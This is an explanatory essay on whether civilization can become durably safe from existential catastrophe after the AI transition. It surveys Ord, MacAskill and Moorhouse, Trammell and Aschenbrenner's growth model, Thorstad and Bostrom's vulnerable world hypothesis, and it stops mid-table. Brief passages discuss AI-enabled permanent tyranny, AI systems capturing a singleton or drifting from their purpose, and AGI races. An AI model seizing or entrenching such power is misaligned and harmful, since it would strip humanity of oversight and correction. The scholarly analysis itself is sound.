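# Existential Security After the AI Transition: Whether a Civilization Can Become Durably Safe from Catastrophe

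## What is existential security, and what stable states could provide it?

Existential security is a condition in which the risk of permanent ruin for humanity is low and stays low. The philosopher Toby Ord gave the term this meaning in *The Precipice* (2020), though some scholars of international relations use it for a security policy built around human survival. Ord argues that the first atomic bomb began a period in which humanity can destroy itself, and that human power has since grown faster than human wisdom. He thinks that within a few centuries, either people will reduce the danger to a level they can sustain or a catastrophe will end the period.

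He guesses that the risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse was about one in a hundred in the twentieth century, and that existential risk in the present century is about one in six. He puts the risk from natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes far lower. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast interview about the book, he explained that *Homo sapiens* would have been very unlikely to survive some 2,000 centuries of these dangers if they carried a risk much above one in a thousand per century. His figures for human-made risk are personal judgments, which he offers as open to revision. The argument depends only on their rough size, because a species is unlikely to survive many centuries at odds like one in six.

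An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe. Besides extinction, Ord counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilization and an inescapable dystopia. By "potential" he means the value of the best futures that people could still realistically achieve, and all three outcomes would destroy most of that value. A dark age that eventually ends does not count, however terrible it is. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, and perhaps one person in ten worldwide, but European civilization did not collapse.

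Philosophers disagree about how to define existential catastrophe precisely. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* sets out four broad approaches. The simplest equates catastrophe with extinction, but this leaves out other outcomes that analysts of dangerous technologies fear at least as much. A definition can instead appeal to a loss of value, either actual or expected. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a case that shows why the choice matters. A totalitarian regime rules the whole world, and a revolution against it is possible but very unlikely. The best futures are still open in principle, so humanity keeps its "potential", yet most of the expected value is gone. A definition that doesn't count this as a catastrophe seems inadequate. The sensible fix is to read "permanent" practically, so that it includes lock-in, a state of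 affairs so stable that later people cannot realistically change it.

Existential security requires the total risk of catastrophe to stay small over the long term, but not zero, which no civilization could reach. A small but constant chance of catastrophe adds up to near certainty over enough centuries. The yearly risk must therefore either keep falling fast enough that the total stays small, or be extremely low and steady. In an essay for *A New Uncertainty Complex*, a chapter of the United Nations Development Programme's 2021/2022 report on human development, Ord draws humanity's chance of long-term survival as a curve that can drop or level off but never climb, because later generations cannot restore the chance of survival lost in a dangerous decade.

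He divides the work into two tasks. The first is to deal with current dangers, such as the threat of nuclear war. The second is to set up lasting safeguards, much like fire brigades and fire-safety codes, so that later dangers never get that far. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Existential security* describes the second task as making eventual failure impossible. That is too strong, for the reason just given.

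Security is only the first of three stages. The second is what Ord calls the long reflection, a period in which humanity, out of immediate danger, takes its time to work out what kind of future it wants. The third is the fulfillment of humanity's potential. An arrangement that makes everyone safe by deciding in advance what that future will be skips the long reflection and may ruin humanity's chance of fulfilling its potential.

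### What the AI transition changes

The AI transition is the period in which AI systems come to match and then exceed humans at most work, including research. Research matters most here because most new dangers and most new protections come from new technology.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the transition would probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Total research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, and the cognitive work that AI systems can do grows several hundred times faster than the human kind. Once the AI share rivals the human share, the total takes off. To estimate how much extra effort a tenfold speed-up needs, they use a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

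growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached and α is a constant. The exponent on S is below one because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent on A is negative because people find the easy ideas first. If effort grows by 4% a year, technology settles at a growth rate of 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25%, which is roughly the historical pace. For technology to grow ten times faster immediately, effort has to jump about 21.5-fold (ten to the power 1/0.75), then grow by 40% a year to sustain that pace as ideas get harder to find. Over ten years, effort would increase about 620-fold. Their conservative projection for the decade after AI systems match human researchers is a ten-million-fold increase in effort, which in the model yields more than three hundred years' worth of progress.

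Research needs more than thinking. Drug trials take time, and laboratories need equipment. The two writers answer that simulation can replace many experiments and that abundant thought would make the rest far better designed. They also raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, which their projection still exceeds. But they calculate in a footnote that if most research steps must happen one after another, the same ten million-fold increase produces growth of just under 20% a year. That is just over ten times the usual rate, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear" once ideas also become harder to find. The tenfold figure is therefore plausible, but it depends on how much of science can proceed without waiting for physical processes.

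The danger to security arises because technology accelerates while human deliberation, elections and treaty conferences do not. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the twentieth century at ten times the speed. In their version, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. A milder acceleration would also leave less time for such decisions, but the effect would be smaller. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a burst of new technology to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe significantly for many years.

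Surviving the arrival of advanced AI therefore does not by itself remove later dangers. Much of the public argument concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject a common view that alignment is decisive, in which humanity loses control for good if it fails and AI systems solve everything else if it succeeds. An AI system that does what its operator wants will also help an operator who wants to build a weapon or stage a coup. Some decisions will come before AI systems are good enough to help with them, and others, such as an agreement to share power, are feasible only before then.

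A defender of the all-or-nothing view can reply that a sufficiently capable and well-meaning AI system would find the way to safety faster than any committee. That may be right, but the system would still have to bring about some particular arrangement of power and technology, and people would have to live in it.

The same technology widens the choice of arrangements. Two countries could place their automated militaries under verifiable restrictions, so that the machines would not carry out an order that broke a treaty. Or both could hand enforcement to a neutral "treaty bot", an AI system that carries out the terms whatever either side later prefers. Nobody has built one for a treaty between great powers, but it would address international law's old lack of a reliable enforcer. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think a global government becomes more likely. One country or coalition might outgrow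 the rest of the world combined and become the government in fact, or the major powers might agree to stronger common institutions because they cannot manage the pace of change separately.

### Candidate end states

Five kinds of world recur in discussions of how the danger of catastrophe could end for good. The first in the table is a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-making authority at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own rule. That authority could be either a world republic or a dictatorship.

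| End state | What holds it in place | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | No rival outside it; enough oversight and force to stop dangerous acts inside it | Capture by a small group or an AI system; a struggle over succession; a grave error that no outsider can correct |
| A few powers bound by verified agreements | Each can check the others, and each loses more by cheating than it gains | Hidden violations; one party gaining so large a lead that it no longer needs the deal; a danger that the terms do not cover |
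| Decentralized world where defense wins | Protection is cheaper than attack, so nobody has to watch everybody | One discovery that favors the attacker and spreads before a defense exists |
| Permanent halt to some technologies | A common ban, with control over the materials, machines or knowledge they need | Rediscovery by a cheaper route; one country that runs ahead in secret |
| Dispersal among the stars | Distance, which keeps any one disaster from reaching every settlement | A threat that travels, such as hostile AI; settlements that still depend on Earth |

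These states overlap more than the table rows suggest. A halt, for example, needs someone to enforce it. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that restraint would not be hard if humanity were a single player, who could develop dangerous powers more carefully. With many countries, if one holds off, another may go ahead and create much the same risk, so he advises against campaigning to slow technology in general. His argument is weaker against a ban on a few named technologies, because each country would have to give up much less, but even a narrow ban will probably need a singleton or verified agreements to enforce it.

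The decentralized world depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend. That balance varies by technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse judge that a swarm of small armed drones currently costs much less to build and operate than to stop. They are more hopeful about defending against engineered diseases, through germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors, stockpiles of protective equipment and early detection of new pathogens. A civilization that relies on defense alone needs defense to have the advantage, or nearly so, in every technology that could end civilization, not just in most of them.

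Ord calculates that settlers who can cross about seven light years at a time could eventually reach the whole galaxy. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a settled star system looks easy to defend, because attackers must cross enormous distances for little gain, and a cloud of dust around the system would almost certainly destroy a craft arriving at close to the speed of light. They know of no standard treatment of the question, however. But if they are right, whoever arrives first keeps what they take, so a hasty division of the stars could become permanent. Dispersal would also come too late to protect anyone during the decades when the first dangerous technologies appear.

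### States that are stable and bad

A world can be very stable without being existentially secure. Permanent tyranny is the clearest example. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and officials who might one day refuse an order. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how AI could end that dependence. A ruler could automate the army and the bureaucracy, store a copy of a perfectly loyal model, and keep replacing the workforce with fresh copies, so that the institution would not deteriorate over time as human ones do.

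Such a regime might be excellent at preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Once it was established, the remaining existential risk could even be close to zero, because the catastrophe would already have happened and little potential would be left to lose. The risk that matters is measured from today and includes the risk that such a tyranny is founded.

A civilization might stagnate permanently if, out of fear, it halted technology so broadly that it never recovered the ability to advance. It would avoid new weapons but remain exposed to asteroids and other natural disasters. Ord notes that without technology, the accumulated risk of such disasters would doom humanity. Mammal species typically last around a million years, while the Earth will stay habitable for roughly a billion. A stagnant world is stable on the scale of human history but not on the longer scale that existential security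 requires. It would also give up most of what people might have achieved, and if nobody could reverse the stagnation, it would itself be an existential catastrophe.

### Four tests

A candidate for lasting safety has to do well on four counts, and the bad states show why no single one will do.

To provide existential security, an arrangement must keep the total risk of catastrophe low, including the risk involved in establishing it (a war to create a world government, for example) and any risk its safeguards create. It must also outlast its founders and survive inventions they did not foresee. National constitutions have lasted for centuries, and AI may allow institutions to last far longer, but existential security requires an arrangement that lasts longer than any on record.

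Legitimacy means that the people who live under the arrangement have good reason to accept it and a real say in its terms. The definition of security does not include legitimacy. Ord writes in his essay for UNDP that a secure world would be "no utopia" and would not guarantee freedom or prosperity. But he also argues that an institution able to keep existential risk low would need very high trust and lasting buy-in from publics and elites in many countries. States are reluctant to give up sovereignty, and the burdens of safety will fall on them unevenly. An arrangement that large populations regard as an imposition has to use its power to suppress them, which is itself a risk. Legitimacy also matters morally, because people may be entitled to refuse some kinds of protection.

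The last test is whether humanity can correct its mistakes. It cannot learn about existential catastrophes by having one, but it will make smaller errors, such as banning a harmless technology or trusting the wrong inspector, and it needs to be able to undo them. The long reflection also depends on this ability, because discovering a better future is useless if institutions don't allow people to pursue it.

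Durability conflicts with the ability to correct mistakes. A treaty bot that enforces its terms forever, even after both parties have come to regret them, is durable but can't be corrected. Ord looks to constitutions as a model for combining the two, because they bind later generations but include a procedure for change. However, a faction that captures the amending body can use that procedure to repeal the safeguards.

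## Can the yearly risk of catastrophe fall toward zero and stay there?

Even a small yearly risk makes a long future very unlikely if it stays constant. The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change for the British government, put the chance of human extinction at 0.1% a year. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century and a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000 years. The chance of surviving 10,000 years, which is less time than people have been farming, is below 1 in 22,000, as the EA Forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out.

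The calculation rests on the hazard rate, written δ, which is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. The chance of getting through a short stretch of time dt is 1 − δ dt. Multiplying these chances together for every stretch up to time t gives the probability of surviving that long:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds)

The integral is cumulative risk, the area under the curve of risk over time. It can exceed one, so it is not a probability. A cumulative risk of 2, for example, leaves a 14% chance of survival. The chance of surviving indefinitely is above zero only if cumulative risk over all time is finite.

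Suppose the yearly risk starts at 0.2%, which is close to Ord's one in six for the century. What happens next depends on how it changes, with t in years:

| Yearly risk | Cumulative risk over all time | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | 10,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.2% | Infinite | 14% | 1 in 485 million | 0 |
| Falls as (1 + t/100)^−1 | Infinite | 62% | 40% | 0 |
| Falls as (1 + t/100)^−2 | 0.2 | 83% | 82% | 82% |
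| Halves every 50 years | 0.14 | 87% | 87% | 87% |

In the second row the risk falls every year, and after 9,900 years it is a hundredth of what it was. The chance of survival still falls toward zero, because the time spent at each level of risk grows as fast as the risk shrinks. Every tenfold increase in elapsed time eventually adds the same amount of cumulative risk and cuts the remaining chance of survival by another 37%. When risk falls with the square of time, each tenfold increase adds only about a tenth as much as the previous one, so cumulative risk levels off at 0.2. A falling yearly risk therefore makes long-run survival possible only if it falls fast enough for the cumulative risk to level off.

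Surviving forever is a demanding standard, though. The slow decline in the second row leaves a 4% chance of surviving a billion years, about as long as the Earth will stay habitable. That is far higher than the chance with no decline.

Asteroids and supervolcanoes keep the yearly risk slightly above zero. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) puts yearly figures on Ord's argument from humanity's long survival. If the natural extinction risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be under one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. It is probably below 1 in 87,000, and the longer record of the genus *Homo* suggests less than 1 in 870,000. At that rate, the risk over 10,000 years is about 1%. The fossil record does not limit the risk from dangers that earlier humans never faced,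 so the chance of a long future depends almost entirely on whether human-made risk can fall to a comparable level.

### Why a richer world might buy more safety

The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Technology has raised human-made risk so far, so the hypothesis requires that trend to reverse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, offer an economic reason why it might. They rebuilt the model from Aschenbrenner's 2020 working paper for the 2024 version and revised the paper again in December 2025.

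Catastrophic risk can be divided into state risk and transition risk. State risk comes from living with existing technologies, such as nuclear arsenals, and lasts as long as the world stays in that condition. Transition risk comes from developing something new, such as an AI system whose effects nobody knows in advance, and ends when the development is over.

If all risk is state risk and depends only on the level of technology, faster progress can't reduce the chance of long-run survival. The world spends less time at each level, so cumulative risk falls, or stays infinite if it was infinite already. This is true even when the next level is more dangerous than the present one, because the world was going to pass through it anyway. But the argument gives no reason to think that advanced technology will be safe. For that, the two economists add a policy response:

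δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

A is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume if they gave up nothing for safety. They consume a share x of that amount, so actual consumption is C = Ax. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a profitable but dangerous process or by funding pandemic detection. The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale.

Three conditions determine how the formula behaves. First, α is above zero, so better technology raises the hazard if policy stays the same, which is consistent with the pessimist's reading of history. Second, β is above one, so each further sacrifice adds less safety. Third, β is greater than α. Replacing x with C/A turns the hazard into δ̄ A^(α−β) C^β, which under this third condition falls as technology improves, provided that people hold their consumption steady and put all the gains into safety. If β were no greater than α, the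 hazard could fall toward zero only if consumption did too.

A planner then chooses x to maximize human welfare, discounting later years at an ordinary rate. As people grow richer, the planner puts more value on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose if civilization ends. A poor society therefore accepts new dangers along with new goods, and the hazard rises. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner starts to give up consumption for safety, and the hazard falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, a name they also use for pollution that rises and then falls as countries grow rich.

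Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At the best policy, the benefit of consuming 1% more, which is proportional to C^(1−γ), must balance the added danger, which is proportional to the hazard multiplied by the value of civilization's future. When γ is above one, the value of the future approaches a ceiling. The hazard then has to shrink in step with C^(1−γ), which is exponential decline, and cumulative risk is finite. When γ equals one, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, like the second row of the table, and survival is impossible. Below one, the hazard settles at a positive constant. So with technology growing at a steady percentage rate and β greater than α, civilization can survive if and only if γ is greater than one. The hazard's eventual rate of decline is

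g × (β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1)

where g is the growth rate of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with γ = 1.5 and g = 2%, which are in line with standard estimates in economics, and with α = 1 and β = 2. The hazard is about 0.1% a year today, peaks in roughly a quarter of a century and eventually falls by 0.4% a year. The chance of survival from now on is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by 0.7 percentage points. They picked α and β partly to make the chart clear, so the 65% illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

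Under the same figures, the share of potential output that people consume shrinks by 1.2% a year in the long run, approaching zero, although consumption itself still grows by 0.8% a year. Nearly everything the economy could produce eventually goes to safety, which is far more caution than any government now shows toward rare disasters.

### Stagnation, pauses and speed

Permanent stagnation keeps the yearly risk at its current level. If that level is above zero, cumulative risk grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that keeps returning the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk may have been much lower then, but people would relive the past century's nuclear standoffs and biological discoveries again and again until one repetition ended in catastrophe.

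Growth that is positive but too slow can fail as well. If technology grows only as a power of time, t^k, survival requires k to exceed (β + γ − 1) / ((β − α)(γ − 1)), which is 5 in the illustration. (The 2024 paper prints α − β in the denominator, evidently a slip, since β is the larger.)

These results concern stopping forever, and they are a much weaker argument against a pause. A ten-year pause at a risk of 0.1% a year lowers the chance of survival by about 1%. Better safeguards built during those ten years could offset that loss.

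Whether faster progress is safer also depends on transition risk, the danger that comes from making discoveries. If that is the only danger, stopping completely is safest. If discovery continues, the effect of speed depends on how the yearly hazard changes with it. Assume that policy is fixed and the hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. When ζ is one, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the years needed to make the same discoveries, so the total risk stays the same. Faster progress increases the total risk when ζ is above one and reduces it when ζ is below one.

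A planner who responds to danger can raise that threshold from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), or 5 in the illustration, once safety efforts are under way. But an increase this large depends on safety measures that cost no more for many experiments than for one, such as monitoring sewage for new pathogens, unlike protective equipment, which every laboratory has to buy for itself. The two economists acknowledge that in other plausible models the benefit of speed would probably disappear.

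In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, takes this as proof that the world should outrun its dangers. That does not follow, because the safest growth rate may be above zero and still be lower than the current one. A passage that 2PM quotes from the paper allows for this when hurried experiments add disproportionate risk.

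### When faster growth removes the chance of survival

The economists give a counterexample to their own optimistic conclusion. Let the hazard be δ = Ax, but let x now fall on a fixed schedule as safeguards improve, x = (1 + t)^−2, whatever technology does. If technology grows as A = (1 + t)^(1/2), the hazard falls as (1 + t)^(−3/2), cumulative risk is 2, and the chance of survival is 14%. If technology instead grows as (1 + t)^(3/2), with the same safeguards, the hazard falls only as (1 + t)^(−1/2), so cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

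A single jump in technology also lowers the chance of survival, though by less. If technology doubles once and safeguards keep to their old schedule, cumulative risk also doubles. A civilization's chance of survival would fall, for example, from 82% to 67%.

If institutions lag behind technology, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns, this case resembles the AI transition more closely than the planner's world does. Some safeguards, such as vaccine design, would speed up along with technology. Whether rapid growth is safe depends on whether the fast safeguards or the slow ones do more to reduce the risk. The growth models can't settle that, because they assume the answer.

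### Doubts about wisdom and wealth

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis has little support. In *High risk, low reward* (2023) he points out that people worry about present risk because new technology has so much destructive power, and future technology will have more. The obvious extrapolation is that risk will rise. The perilous period would also have to be short. At 20% per century, the chance of getting through two centuries is 64%, through ten it is 11%, and through fifty it is about 1 in 70,000. (Thorstad goes on to calculate what this means for the value of reducing risk, and he separately doubts that settling space would help in time.)

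One common hope is that humanity will grow wiser. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who popularized the phrase "time of perils", thought that people had become powerful without becoming wise, and Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad objects that neither explains what this growth would consist of, why it should come soon, or how it would cut risk many times over. On patience, institutions that represent future generations exist, but voters may reject a government much more patient than they are. On unity, he notes that at least two countries already hold more than 15% of the world's people. Even compared with a country that has 5%, a government of all humanity would protect only twenty times as many people, so he reckons it would care at most twenty times as much about their survival.

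He is right that the appeal to wisdom is vague, but the argument about unity overlooks that uniting rival states would also end the competition between them, which is one reason to build dangerous things. A country may race to build a weapon it would rather nobody had. Removing that motive could reduce risk by more than a factor of twenty, or not at all if the main danger came from terrorists instead of states.

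Thorstad calls the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he has two main doubts about it. One is that safety is a global public good. Each country bears the full burden of its own precautions but receives only part of the benefit, so all of them do too little, and short election cycles make this worse. The planner in the model does not face these problems.

The world appears to spend far less on reducing existential risk than is justified. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. One percent of world output is roughly $1 trillion. Ord estimates that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider that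 a great underestimate because it leaves out the cost of regulation and general disaster prevention, but even a hundred times as much would be only about 1% of $1 trillion.

More wealth won't necessarily close this gap. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 EA Forum discussion of the original model, argued that countries fund dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. Companies have a similar problem. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and finds that the danger depends on market structure and institutions as well as on the technology. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner but can raise or lower the risk.

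Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their result requires near-optimal policy. They respond that slowing technology reduces cumulative risk only if policy failure is severe and lasting. That puts the burden of proof on pessimists, but failures of international coordination are often severe and lasting.

Trammell has since raised the possibility, in an interview with the research institute Epoch AI, that new products could make rich people less willing to sacrifice consumption for safety. In the model, growth gives people more of the same goods, and each addition matters less to them. If AI leads instead to immortality pills or devices that produce overwhelming pleasure, a wealthy society might accept a higher risk of disaster to keep getting them. He thinks this effect has usually been outweighed in the past, and hopes it will be again.

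Thorstad also doubts that consumption is the main source of danger. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, risk rises with consumption and falls with the output of a separate safety sector. That fits climate change, where consumption burns fuel, but the people most worried about existential risk mainly fear engineered pathogens and misaligned AI, which come from technology. Moving workers and scientists into safety is not always enough either, because safety research can itself be dangerous, as with a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth that could also direct one toward it.

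Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that their newer model withstands his criticism. They are partly right, because the hazard now rises with technology itself and a Kuznets curve still appears. But the asteroid example still applies. In the new formula, a large enough sacrifice of consumption can bring the hazard arbitrarily close to zero at any level of technology. Suppose some small part of the risk remains however much is sacrificed, because it comes from people who ignore every ban or from the safeguards themselves. Cumulative risk is then infinite again unless that part also shrinks over time, however rich and careful everyone else becomes.

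### Would AI end the perils?

AI might end the time of perils by placing civilization under a single entity able to manage every existential risk. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote as too large for his paper. It deserves consideration because AI is the only development that might both end the time of perils as early and reduce risk as steeply as he requires.

In one version of the argument, the arrival of advanced AI is a danger that humanity passes through once. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that superintelligent AI may kill everyone, but that if it doesn't, the risk may not persist. A one-time danger adds a finite amount to cumulative risk. A transition with a 10% chance of catastrophe, for example, adds about 0.11 and then nothing more. But surviving the transition ends only the risk from the transition itself. Powerful AI systems would still exist afterwards,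 as would people willing to misuse them, and both are sources of state risk.

The post's bolder claim is that a benign AI system might gain a permanent advantage over all rivals and neutralize the other dangers. Its author gives a 5 or 10% chance that this or some other development will secure humanity's survival. If there is a 5% chance that the hazard soon drops to almost nothing and a 95% chance that it stays at 0.1% a year, the probability of surviving 10,000 years is about 5%. That is over a thousand times higher than the 1 in 22,000 chance if the hazard were certain to stay at 0.1%. Over long periods, nearly all of the chance of survival comes from the possibility that the pessimistic model is wrong. But when a reader asked why the figure was 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, the author answered that it was a subjective judgment. The calculation shows that a constant hazard is a poor guide under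 uncertainty, but it gives no independent evidence that AI will make the world safe.

AI could also lower the risk through the economists' mechanism, by making people rich quickly and speeding up research on protection. That mechanism would still have its weaknesses, because wealth does not make rivals trust one another and faster research helps only if safeguards keep pace with the dangers.

A ruling AI system would avoid the problem of rivals, but it would have its own yearly risk of failure. It could misjudge a new technology, fall under the control of a few people, or slowly drift from its purpose. If the chance of a fatal failure stays at 1 in 10,000 a year, civilization has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years, even if the system removes every other danger. For the system to be no more dangerous than nature probably is, its yearly chance of fatal failure would have to be almost ninety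 times lower.

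## Could some technology destroy civilization by default?

In the growth models, danger rises smoothly with technology, and enough sacrifice can always hold it down. A single discovery could break both assumptions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has been lucky not to draw one yet, and if it did, it could not uninvent the technology.

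Nuclear weapons show what he means by luck. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. But the physicist Leo Szilard could not have known that in 1933, when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make a bomb, governments could not have kept the secret for long, because other scientists would have rediscovered it. Nor could they have rid the world of glass and metal.

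Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses this term for a world like the present one, which has three features. First, states cannot watch people closely enough to stop every small group from doing something that over 99% of the population strongly opposes. Second, no reliable mechanism makes countries cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or convenience, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

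Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP that lasts over a decade. That death toll, as a share of population, is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. Most people would still survive a disaster at this threshold, so devastation need not be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom chose the lower bar because even a disaster of that size could outweigh reasonable objections to drastic preventive measures. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

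### Four kinds of vulnerability

In a Type-1 vulnerability, or "easy nukes", a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual, the people who would choose to destroy civilization, will very probably devastate it. A more destructive technology can pose this threat even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years. Bostrom finds it plausible that the residual includes more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, and that no punishment would deter them. Such people do exist, since Al-Qaeda and the sect Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

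A Type-2a vulnerability, or "safe first strike", gives powerful actors, usually states, a strong incentive to use the destructive power they have. During the Cold War, missile submarines made a surprise attack unattractive because the attacker could not expect to destroy them all and would suffer retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each side would have had reason to strike first. This deterrent may have been weak at times. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period when American forces knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. A race to build superintelligent AI could create similar incentives, since the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to a more reckless rival.

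In a Type-2b vulnerability, or "worse global warming", many people each gain from an act that does slight harm, and the combined harm is devastating. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so the world faces 15 or 20 degrees Celsius of warming instead of about 3. He admits in a note that complex life would probably not have evolved on such a planet. A more realistic version would involve an artificial chemical, useful to industry, whose effect on the climate appeared only after a long delay.

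In a Type-0 vulnerability, or "surprising strangelets", responsible people go ahead with a technology after ordinary checks, wrongly believing that its benefits outweigh its risks. Neither malice nor rivalry is involved. Strangelets are hypothetical clumps of exotic matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of the same, and a particle accelerator could conceivably produce one.

### Physics disasters and flawed calculations

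In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first nuclear test confirmed this in 1945. Nine years later, American scientists calculated that their Castle Bravo test would yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It yielded 15. They had assumed that only one form of lithium in the bomb, lithium-6, would contribute to the reaction, but lithium-7 contributed even more. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom considers it lucky that the scientists made their mistake in this calculation rather than the one about the atmosphere.

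Physicists usually argue that accelerators are safe because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon. The Moon's survival rules out a high chance of disaster more easily than a small one. On the most cautious calculations in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving until now even if an accelerator carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe.

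The Earth's own survival is even weaker evidence because, as Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. They therefore use evidence that doesn't depend on humanity's luck. The survival of other planets and very old stars limits how often black holes or strangelets can destroy such bodies. For vacuum decay, a bubble of altered space expanding at the speed of light that nobody could see coming, the evidence is the Earth's formation date. If vacuum decay were common, almost all civilizations would live on planets that formed much earlier than the Earth did. They conclude with 99.9% confidence that natural catastrophes sterilize a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years. Natural collisions should trigger any such disaster at least a thousand times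 as often as accelerators do, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the yearly risk from accelerators below one in a trillion.

Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that the date is uninformative about dangers that strike planets only after they form. In their extended paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the date only for vacuum decay. This seems a good answer because vacuum decay would also prevent planets from forming. Kent also objected that, on the most cautious assumptions, natural disasters would be only ten times as frequent as those from accelerators. That objection still carries weight, and the bound would then rise to one in ten billion a year, which is still very small.

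Any such figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula in which X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one in a thousand that disaster follows if it does, the risk from a flawed report is one in a million. The true risk is then about a thousand times the reported one. These error rates may be optimistic. An influential analysis of strangelets at the Brookhaven laboratory's collider needed about 30 steps, so an error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected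 the survival argument in its safety case.

The chance of disaster if a safety argument is flawed is mostly guesswork, so the formula is more useful as a warning than as a way to calculate risk. Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments. For example, a safety study for the Large Hadron Collider gives three reasons not to fear black holes, and the later ones apply even if the earlier ones fail. Physics disasters are probably a small part of existential risk. But the reassurance from nature does not cover things nature has never produced, such as engineered microbes.

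### Which remedies suit which dangers?

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world. They work very differently across the four types:

| Remedy | Easy nukes (Type-1) | Safe first strike (Type-2a) | Worse global warming (Type-2b) | Surprising strangelets (Type-0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict technology | Yes, while the ban holds | Yes, while the ban holds | Yes, while the ban holds | Yes, if someone suspects the danger in time |
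| Change motives | Very little | Some help, because there are few actors | Little | No, because nobody intends harm |
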